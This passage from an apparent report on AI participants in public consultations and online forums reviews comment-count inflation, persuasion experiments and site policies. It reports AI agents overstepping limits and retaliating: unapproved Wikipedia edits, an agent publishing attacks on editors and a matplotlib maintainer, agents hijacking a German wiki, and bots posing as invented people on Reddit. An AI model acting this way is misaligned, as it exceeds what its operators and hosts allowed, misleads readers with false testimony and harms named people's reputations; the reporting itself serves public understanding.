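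Most public comments came from a small number of dockets. In GAO's random sample of ten proposed tax rules, a rule on religious exemptions from health coverage received 11,050 comments, and the other nine received 280 between them. The average was 1,133, though half the rules drew 11 comments or fewer. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 44 US agencies, 30.6 million of them from the FCC. Any estimate of AI's share of all comments would therefore depend heavily on whether the sample included a few giant dockets.

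The totals can also be wrong. In the summer of 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed giving political appointees more power over research grants, and reporters cited about 500,000 comments as a measure of public concern. McKenzie (2026), for example, reported 496,769. Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, explained how easily anyone could have inflated the figure. When a commenter attached a file, the form asked how many people or organisations it represented, and the site added whatever number the commenter typed to the public total. Haddad and Marcum tested this on a land management docket that had 310 comments. They attached one file and typed 999,999, and the next day the site displayed more than a million comments.

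They guessed that the real OMB total was close to the 50,000 or so comments already on the site, which was too low. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reported that OMB had posted 164,654 comments by October, against a displayed total of 496,606. Some of the remaining 332,000 may be real supporters, because the question was meant to count letters submitted together. A charity that uploaded 5,000 members' letters in one file was supposed to type 5,000.

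Marcum and Haddad then compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most totals matched closely, but a maintenance order for one type of Airbus aircraft had supposedly received 656,575 comments, of which the agency had posted four. Other gaps have an innocent cause, since the Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

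The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 but did not correct the old totals. A reader who replied to the original post thought the removal could make things worse, because established groups might tell every member to submit separately, giving officials far more to sort. The reader had checked large bulk submissions from 2005 to 2020 and found inflated numbers only from groups that were not legitimate organisations. The reader proposed accepting bulk uploads only from organisations that supply a tax number. This rule would also suit organisations that use AI agents, because the agency would know whom to hold responsible for the total.

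One person could add almost a million comments with one attachment, without using AI, so a venue that bans agents but publishes an unchecked total remains just as easy to mislead.

### Why the scandals look worse than the counts

Both accounts can be accurate because they mostly come from different dockets. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), reports that energy projects and environmental rules have drawn large volumes of comments, often with the help of automation and AI. Companies and campaigners have a lot at stake in those decisions, whereas few people would pay for a campaign about a rule that affects a handful of businesses. Researchers who pick dockets at random will therefore mostly find ones with few comments, while journalists will look at those with many.

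The two also measure different harms. Officials who say they coped mean they got through the reading. Most comments from a mass campaign repeat one another, and after grouping similar comments, Spangher and colleagues could link 27% to 87% of the groups, depending on the agency, to an official response. The people whose names appeared on emails in Southern California had a different complaint, and a docket that staff handled easily could still contain many false names.

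As AI improves, counts of duplicate comments may make organized campaigns look smaller than they are. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* found that form letters made up only about 16% of the first 51,000 comments posted on the grants proposal, and called the opposition overwhelmingly grassroots. That description may well be right, since scientists had good reason to object. But if a campaign had used AI to reword its template for each supporter, as the IRS officials described, its letters would have looked spontaneous.

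The quickest way to estimate how many comments were submitted in the names of people who never sent them would be to take a random sample of dockets, including those that drew little attention, and contact the supposed senders. South Coast's staff also contacted supposed senders, but this check would use addresses obtained from another source.

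## Experiments with AI participants in public debate

An official who suspects that a machine wrote a letter usually has only the text to judge by and cannot confirm the suspicion, but experimenters know which letters a machine wrote and can check whether readers guess correctly.

### Can officials tell?

Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes a test on a real US consultation in 2019. Idaho wanted federal permission to change Medicaid, its public health insurance for people on low incomes, partly by adding work reporting requirements. Weiss took GPT-2, a small language model that anyone could download, and trained it further on 18,896 comments from similar consultations in other states, after swapping the place names for Idaho ones. The model produced about 179,000 comments. He read some 2,000, kept 1,001 that were coherent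 and relevant, and had a program submit them over four days. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the agency received. When the consultation closed, he told the agency and withdrew them.

He then paid online workers to sort 50 of the machine's comments from 50 that other people had sent. The 108 workers who passed a warm-up test were right 49.6% of the time. They judged 69% of the machine's comments and 67% of the others to be human, so they seem to have been unable to tell them apart by the wording. They judged a few real people's comments to be human less often than the machine's, apparently because those comments still contained a campaign's instruction, "[Insert Comment Here]".

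The workers were not officials, and they spent about 13 seconds on each comment, so a careful reader might do better. Weiss had also discarded half of the generated comments he read, which made the model look better than it was. But a current model's output would need far less filtering than GPT-2's, and a reader who cannot identify GPT-2's better comments would probably struggle to identify a current model's. The website stopped accepting comments from one internet address after 897, so Weiss sent the rest from addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt.

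Many of the comments made fair points, such as that reporting rules would cause sick people to lose their insurance. But others claimed to be from a social worker with 35 years' experience and a parent with diabetes, neither of whom existed. An official who treated the social worker's account of her clients as evidence would have been misled, and reading it more closely would probably not have helped.

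In 2020, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested how state legislators responded to AI-written letters. According to their Brookings account, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and the researchers then trained GPT-3 on these letters to write more. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that they sent about 32,000 emails, half written by students and half by the model, to more than 7,000 legislators. Legislators answered the model's letters almost as often as the students'.

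A reply is weak evidence that anyone believed the letter, because an office may answer all its mail politely. The replies do show that the machine-written letters took up staff time much as the students' letters did. The experiment did not test whether the letters changed any votes, which is what the losing side in Southern California wanted to know about the gas heater emails.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

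On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members award a "delta" to the writer of a reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling the members.

The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), sets out the procedure:

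1. Software skipped any post that needed knowledge from after 2023, and assigned each of the others at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. For the third kind, the team trained a model on comments that had won deltas in the past.
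2. The models drafted 16 candidate replies.
3. Another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and an account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

Generic replies received a delta 17% of the time, personalised replies 18%, and replies in the forum's own style 9%. Direct replies from ordinary members received one about 3% of the time. The generic and personalised replies also did better than those of about 98% of members who commented often.

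These figures are weak evidence. The AI's score comes from the best of 16 drafts, while the 3% covers every human reply, however hasty. The team commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because the rest later disappeared. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. Those totals probably include follow-up comments and the dropped posts, so they need not contradict the summary, but they show how much the rate depends on what is counted. The university said the results would not be published, which makes it hard for anyone else to resolve these questions.

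The accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of these false identities. An honest, labelled agent could use only the arguments, so its persuasion rate might be much lower.

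The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the team planned to tell the community when it was over. The team defended the secrecy because paid volunteers know they are being observed and may behave differently. Critics objected that members had never consented. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval but had given the lead researcher a warning. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* adds that the university promised to consult online communities before future studies of this kind.

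There is some reason for secrecy, since people who expect bots may argue differently. But a forum could announce that agents would appear in some threads for a few months, without naming them, and let members decide whether to stay. The experiment would have been somewhat less realistic, but people would have been spared from confiding in a bot posing as a survivor.

Lee said that Reddit's rules and the forum's own rules already prohibited what the team did, yet the accounts lasted four months, and no member raised a suspicion with them that AI was writing the comments. Because a researcher approved every comment, the accounts were not autonomous in the sense relevant here. A ban that covered only autonomous agents would therefore have allowed them, but a rule against invented identities would have prohibited them.

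### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Experiments with consenting subjects give better data, but in a more artificial setting. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The models were told to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Presenting a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average, against 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which is consistent with the tiny gap between the generic and personalised replies on Reddit.

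A single 200-word message from a model moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model also moved it by 41% to 52% more than that. An agent that can reply to people in a forum therefore has more scope to persuade than one that sends a single letter to a consultation.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other strategies. The team estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of under six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly, and a model that checked its claims might be slower but almost as persuasive.

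*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. Subjects did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching, with access to the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

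The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and pace. The debaters wrote about 54 words a message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI had been sending 294 words almost at once. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did as well as the coached debaters.

A forum could impose similar limits on everyone without having to identify the agents, but this would hurt members who like to write long, careful posts. It also would not make agents equal to ordinary members, since the slowed AI was still about twice as persuasive as random members of the public, whose effect was 4.7 points. Subjects' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, so a forum cannot rely on readers to filter out an agent's mistakes.

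### AI as a mediator

A mediator helps a group reach a conclusion without putting forward a view of its own. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Each member writes an opinion, and the machine drafts statements that the group might share, then revises them in response to members' criticism. In their account of earlier systems, Low and colleagues report that people in a large UK study rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators.

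Most objections to AI agents do not apply to the machine as a mediator, because every opinion still comes from a person and the machine casts no votes and invents no supporters. Its success therefore gives little reason to admit agents as participants, who would add opinions of their own. The old limit also remains, because people still have to read, write and come back for the next round.

Mediation concentrates power in whoever sets up the machine. Low and colleagues used their own platform to compare ten ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions. Two of them used the same model in the same way and differed only in the instruction. When asked for a position the majority would endorse, the model wrote statements that AI judges scored at 1.4 to 1.8 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. When asked to be specific, it scored 2.9 to 3.9. The judges disagreed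 about which of the two represented the participants better, and the comparison covered only ten discussions, so it does not establish which instruction is better. It still shows that a council using such a tool should publish the instruction, because a few words in it can determine whether residents appear to agree on something vague or something definite.

### AI as a member of the group

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports a four-day experiment that divided 221 students among nine online threads, where they mostly shared Thanksgiving stories. Some threads had only students, while others also included either plain AI agents or AI agents that played a character with a background and a writing style.

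In the threads without AI, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% in threads with plain agents and 21% in threads with characters. The students' own posts were also more varied when agents took part. Their average similarity was about 0.30, down from 0.40 without AI, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. But students wrote about two comments each in every kind of thread, with or without agents, and between 55% and 58% posted a second time. There were only three threads of each kind, so the gain in variety could also be partly due to which students happened to be in them.

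The plain agents mostly asked questions. The characters talked about themselves, using "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, and told stories about lives they had not lived. Posing as people brought little benefit, since the plain agents widened the discussion just as much and only they made students feel more heard. However, the plain agents reduced the replies that students sent one another from 0.48 to 0.35 per person, while the characters did not. A forum that wants an agent to make sure newcomers get an answer doesn't need it to pose as a person, although people might reply less readily to a labelled agent.

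Agents' own comments tend to be more alike than people's. In simulated Reddit threads, Chakraborty and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.54 between plain agents' comments, compared with 0.23 between people's. Giving the agents characters lowered the average only to 0.46. It was 0.32 on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write all the posts, perhaps because the agents there run on many different models. Agents seem to help a discussion more by answering people than by adding opinions.

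The share of agents in a group may also matter. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and agents describe the same abstract shape to one randomly chosen partner after another for 40 rounds, until the group settled on common wording. When agents made up one eighth of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in a group of people alone. When agents made up a third, the descriptions were 23% less alike, and agents already supplied 61% of the words in them. When agents made up three quarters, agreement returned, but the group adopted the agents' kind of wording, such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The group with one eighth agents had settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

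A cap of one agent per person would not prevent this kind of drift, because agents could still make up a third of a forum's members, each with a different, honest owner. The experiment is too small to establish a safe threshold. It involved 127 people and seems to have had only one group of 24 for each condition, so some of the differences may come from who was in each group. A weaker model at the same one-third share did not disrupt agreement. The task was also to describe a shape, which is very different from arguing about a library.

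*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, reports an experiment closer to politics. In it, 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. They argued their own case in a group of AI agents, sent an agent to argue for them, or gave their views to one AI that decided alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. On a scale where the lone AI scores 0 and speaking for oneself scores 100, having a delegate scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. People also changed their minds more when they spoke for themselves, a benefit that Lazar and Manuali feared would be lost with political delegates. But those who spoke for themselves debated only with AI agents, so the experiment did not compare delegates with a discussion among citizens.

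The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. An agent gained influence over the final budget if its owner told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Speaking later also helped. The choice of model mattered too, with Claude Opus 5 ahead of four rivals and Mistral Large behind them. Giving everyone one delegate would therefore not give everyone an equal voice, because owners who know which instructions work, or can pay for the stronger model, would do better. A venue could set the length and order of messages, and might have to supply the model itself. In an earlier version with no budget to divide, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. An official might mistake such agreement for public consensus.

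### Suspicion and labels

When asked after Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, 61% of the students in all-human threads thought that one of the others was an AI, compared with 64% to 66% in threads that included agents. The question may have prompted the suspicion, and students in 2026 have reason to expect AI in an experiment. Even so, a forum that quietly keeps agents out might gain little trust from it, because members cannot see that the ban is working.

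Labels would help members identify AI-written messages, but the effects of labeling are mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive, while Chakraborty and colleagues cite work showing that people trust someone less after learning that AI was involved. These findings are compatible, because a reader may trust the sender less and still find the argument convincing. In the shape-describing game, people at first resisted wording from partners they believed were AI, but accepted it as more of the group adopted it.

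A label therefore helps a reader judge testimony, but it offers little protection against a large volume of arguments. If labelled agents lose trust and unlabelled ones do not, operators who want trust have a reason to omit the label, so a labelling rule needs some penalty for omitting it. These experiments do not test whether people stop writing to an agency once they suspect that machines are writing too, which matters more to a consultation than how people rate any one message.

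### What a paid session leaves out

Researchers in the persuasion experiments paid strangers about £12 an hour to hold a one-to-one conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the 2026 political tests. Most forum readers give a stranger's post much less time. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues doubted whether people outside a survey would sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations. Persuasion may also work differently among people who know one another, and forum regulars have reputations that an anonymous chat partner lacks.

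Experimenters also tend to choose uncontroversial topics. Students discussed holidays, and *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), which studies how opinions pass between neighbours in a small network of people and AI, deliberately avoids highly divisive politics. Such topics make the agents' effect easier to see, but the results are weak evidence of how agents would affect a planning dispute in which one side has hired them.

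Members of a real forum can also leave. An experimenter can count the subjects who drop out of a one-hour session, but not the members who gradually leave a forum over a year because it no longer feels worth the effort. A forum might lose its best contributors even if every measure taken in a single session improved.

An effect can also shrink over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their subjects again, typically ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation with an agent probably does little lasting harm or good. Someone who talks with agents in the same forum every day for a year might forget each conversation just as quickly, or might shift a little further each time.

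## What happened on forums and review sites that banned, labelled or admitted AI

Websites have dealt with AI participants for much longer than any experiment has lasted. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some sites have banned AI text, some have admitted AI agents under supervision, and one opened solely for AI agents. Few have measured the results, and the best data come from X, which publishes every note and rating in its fact-checking programme.

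### Licensed bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, provided that a person answers for each one. Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in 2024, defines a bot as software that edits without further human decisions once someone has launched it. Approval takes several steps:

1. The operator, who should be an editor in good standing, creates a separate account whose name shows that it is a bot. They file a public request that sets out exactly what the bot will do, with links to discussions in which other editors supported the task.
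2. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, usually allows a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes while other editors comment.
3. The group approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
4. The bot runs, normally at no more than twenty edits a minute. The operator remains responsible for its edits and has to answer questions about them in person, not through the bot.
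5. Any administrator may immediately block an account that runs automated tasks without approval.

Unsupervised bots are generally not allowed even to correct spelling, because nobody can rule out every false correction in advance. An agent that writes whole articles would have little chance of approval.

Wikipedia also restricts text that people paste in from chatbots. In August 2025, editors agreed that obviously AI-generated articles could skip the usual week of discussion before deletion. They adopted a stricter guideline in March 2026 after a debate among more than 40 editors, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). It bars AI-generated content from new and existing articles. Editors may still use a model for some translation and to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content of its own. The library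 resident's letter, which a chatbot drafted from her notes, would probably break this rule.

The main reason for the ban is accuracy. Wiki Education, a charity that trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, ran the Pangram detector on 3,078 articles by its participants and found 178 that looked AI-written. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reported that more than two thirds of those 178 failed verification. They typically cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the claim. This is harder to catch than an invented source, because a volunteer has to read the source to discover the problem. Wiki Education's later *Generative AI and Wikipedia* again found that text flagged by the detector was likely to fail verification. These results describe text that people pasted with little editing, because the detector may miss a careful writer's AI-assisted article.

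The accuracy argument could weaken as models improve. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, conceded in June 2026 that newer models invent less but still called the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026).

In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles without approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised a language model's style. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, and an editor blocked it. When editors later asked about its purpose, it posted a complaint about their conduct, then published a blog post that portrayed them as hostile.

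Gizmodo reported that the operator had told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but that the agent chose the articles and made the changes without his approval. He also said that he "might have suggested" the protest post, so the agent's most independent-looking act may have been partly his idea. The agent had volunteered a name for its operator, but editors could hardly act on it, because Wikipedia forbids people to reveal one another's identities and an agent might invent a name.

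TomWikiAssist worked at a human pace, so editors could not spot it by its speed or volume, as they had spotted older bots. Later that month they reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which hid behind home internet connections and ignored warnings until they blocked it.

An agent's operator may also be a large company. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reported that none of the edits appeared on pages general readers see, though the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The foundation said it was "deeply concerned" about rogue agents on sites like its own, according to Holt's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (2026).

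A smaller German wiki fared worse when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked it earlier in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Wikipedia's process makes operators answerable if they apply for approval, but in these cases nobody applied, and the sites had to work out who was responsible.

### AI writers and human judges on X

X, formerly Twitter, lets AI write Community Notes alongside people, but only human volunteers rate them. The notes are short, sourced corrections to misleading posts, and X displays one only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this arrangement. X adopted it in September 2025 and labels the AI notes for raters.

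An AI writer must pass a test before it can publish Community Notes on X, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme. It needs an account with a verified email address and phone number. X checks the writer's 50 latest trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and a model trained on past ratings must rate enough of them as promising. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun the test, 32 had gone on to publish notes, and 19 were still active.

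A writer's quota then depends on its record. X subtracts the number of notes that raters rejected from the number they found helpful and divides by the total, leaving out notes that too few people have rated. A writer with 15 helpful notes and 5 rejected ones out of 100 scores 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A score of 20% allows 500. Human writers average about 10.4% helpful and 9.0% rejected, so they would score 1.4%. The rule limits flooding without anyone having to detect AI, because poor notes reduce a writer's quota.

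AI-written Community Notes do well, but how well depends on the comparison. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compared all the AI notes from the first seven months with all the human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts.

| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
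|---|---|---|
| All notes (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Posts that one AI writer covered (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| As above, counting only people who rated every note on a post (Li and Bakker) | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The first comparison favours AI because AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people also write many notes about cryptocurrency spam. The second puts AI at a disadvantage because its notes usually arrived later. They had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes, and X's algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. The third comparison largely avoids both problems. It shows a difference in the share shown that is too small to be reliable, but the AI notes had significantly higher helpfulness scores. They were probably somewhat better than human notes on the same posts, but not twice as good.

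Raters praised AI notes for neutral language and good sources. Their most common complaint was that a note wasn't needed. This accounted for 50.6% of the unfavourable ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of the unfavourable ratings of human notes. AI writers often corrected jokes. The R Street Institute estimated that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours over the seven months rating AI notes they thought unnecessary.

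The larger worry is that a few operators now write so many of the notes. Soon after the launch, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of them, Indicator found. In June a single system, the Community Writer, produced 52%. It was built by the team that runs Community Notes, and it uses X's Grok models both to draft notes and to screen the drafts, so an error the models share could pass through both stages.

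People still decide which notes appear, but they can choose only from the notes proposed. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it, but some may have stopped writing notes. The number of displayed notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer's share was still 52% at the end, everyone else together was producing about 89% of the original number (0.48 × 1.86). This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different months, but it suggests that AI notes replaced some human ones as well as adding to them. R Street Institute had found steady human output up to March 2026.

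These ratings measure whether people with different politics approve of a note, which is a good test for a correction that readers can check against its source. The arrangement would be harder to use in a consultation, where nobody rates the letters and much of their value comes from testimony that readers can't check against a source.

### Stack Overflow's ban

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, banned AI-generated answers in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Its moderators objected that the answers were easy to produce and looked good but were too often wrong. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) later checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 of the site's questions and found that 52% contained incorrect information. Participants in the study overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Current models are far better at programming, so these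 figures support the 2022 decision more than they support keeping the ban.

The ban soon caused a dispute over enforcement. In 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing most posts on suspicion of AI use, because it believed they were punishing people who had written their own answers. Many moderators went on strike from June until August, when the two sides agreed on new terms.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful. The quality of the remaining posts, judged by votes, did not change significantly. Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers could not stop people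 from asking a chatbot privately instead.

This does not show whether the ban helped. It began within a week of ChatGPT's release, so comparing the site before and after cannot separate the effects of the two, and there is no otherwise identical site that allowed AI answers. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, found no comparable decline in Reddit's programming forums. They attributed the difference to stronger social ties on Reddit, but the sites also differ in their moderation, their users and the kinds of questions people ask.

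The same difficulty affects any comparison between Wikipedia, X and Stack Overflow. Each site's rule came with a different purpose and a different system for checking work. Communities also often ban AI because they already have a problem, so a forum with a ban may look worse than one without, even if the ban is working. Reddit offers a better test, since thousands of its forums share the same software and adopt their rules at different times. Researchers could compare forums that banned AI in one month with similar forums that banned it a year later. They would still need a way to count the AI posts that moderators missed.

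### Reddit and smaller communities

Reddit leaves many of its rules to the volunteers who run each forum. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that, across the site, Reddit asks an account to prove it is run by a person only when the company already suspects it isn't. Bought upvotes cost about two cents each, and Novaknown estimates that 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post high enough for chatbots to start quoting it. If so, a seller can influence people who never visit Reddit as well as those who do. Reddit also has a commercial stake in the posts, since it sells advertising beside them and licenses them to Google as human conversation.

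Reddit's systems banned some of the University of Zurich's fake accounts during the experiment but missed the others. In October 2026 the company announced that people would have to log in even to read, partly to curb scraping and automated traffic, as Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reported. The requirement makes automated reading harder, but it doesn't stop people from buying old accounts and posting from them.

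The moderators of r/opensource, a forum about software whose code anyone can use and change, barred AI projects in October 2026. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, reported that the rules added at the same time also shut out people who maintain a project alone and people who do not speak English, though a rule against AI is not aimed at either group. Moderators can easily check proxies such as team size, but these proxies exclude some of the people whom admission is supposed to help.

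The administrators of datasci.social, a server on the social network Mastodon, added the rule "Only human users" in August 2026, after sign-up attempts by AI bots rose more than tenfold. In the announcement, Szell (2026) admitted that the bots "won't care". But the rule lets people know what to expect, and gives moderators a clear reason to remove an account without arguing over the quality of its posts.

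At its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), Libera.Chat, a chat network that many software projects use, reaffirmed its ban on autonomous agents that could "wander", after earlier ones had caused trouble for their own administrators. Members also discussed requiring bots that send AI-written messages to carry a mark. Together, these rules would allow a labelled bot to answer questions in its own channel but keep roaming agents out, which reflects the difference in risk better than a ban on all AI text. None of these communities has published a measure of what its rule achieved.

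### Code from strangers

Open-source projects invite strangers to submit changes, which volunteers called maintainers review. In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a person to understand and take responsibility for each change, and because the maintainers had set the task aside for newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

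The code may have been good, and maintainers can test code more directly than officials can test testimony, so the listeners' argument for admission is unusually strong here. But the maintainers had left an easy task open so that a person could learn from it, and a correct solution from an agent defeats that purpose. The agent also published an attack that put Shambaugh's reputation at risk, while its operator remained unnamed. A person who did this would have risked their own standing with other developers, and requiring a named operator would restore some of that risk.

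The experience of the curl project, which maintains software for transferring data, shows how much the quality of AI-assisted work depends on the person using the tools. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended its cash rewards for security reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless submissions, many of them AI-written. Months earlier he had praised a researcher who used AI tools to find dozens of genuine faults in curl and checked the results before sending them. A ban on AI would have excluded those reports too. Ending the rewards removed the reason to send careless ones, but honest researchers who had relied on the money also lost it.

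### A forum for agents only

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit but designed for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). But the security company Wiz, which found the site's database exposed, counted only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

In some respects Moltbook resembled a human network. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, found that a small number of accounts did most of the posting and that a typical pair of agents was about three steps apart, though it cautions that many kinds of network have these properties. Attention was even more uneven than among people. A study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that a tenth of the posts received almost 97% of the upvotes.

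The agents did not behave much like a deliberating group. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tracked whether the content of their posts changed in response to feedback or to the agents they talked with. It found "interaction without influence", and each agent's posts apparently depended on its model or its first instructions. On this evidence, thousands of agents could exchange comments without any of them changing its mind. Most of these agents seem to have received no instruction to weigh objections, so agents whose operators give them one might do better.

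People also steered much of the activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human prompting. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posts regularly, while one that its owner keeps prompting does not. About 15% of active agents posted regularly and about 55% clearly irregularly. None of the viral episodes the paper traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is indirect evidence, because an unusual configuration could also make an agent post irregularly. *Let There Be Claws* concluded that public records alone cannot show how much of the activity humans prompted.

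Reddit struggles to keep AI agents out, and Moltbook, a forum meant for agents, could not stop people from posting. A venue that gives agents a separate channel should expect people to post there too, so it shouldn't treat the contributions as the independent opinions of machines. It would learn more from a record of who operates each agent. On Moltbook, such a record would have shown that 1.5 million apparent participants had only 17,000 operators.

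### Reviews by customers who do not exist

Estimates of AI-written reviews on large sites are fairly low, and they come mainly from companies that sell detection. Pangram tested nearly 30,000 reviews of best-selling Amazon products in 2025 and flagged about 3%. The Transparency Company, which looks for fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024 and judged 2.3 million, also about 3%, to be partly or wholly AI-written. It considered nearly 14% of all the reviews likely to be fake, so more than three quarters of the reviews it suspected contained no AI text that it could detect. A perfect ban on AI would have left those reviews in place.

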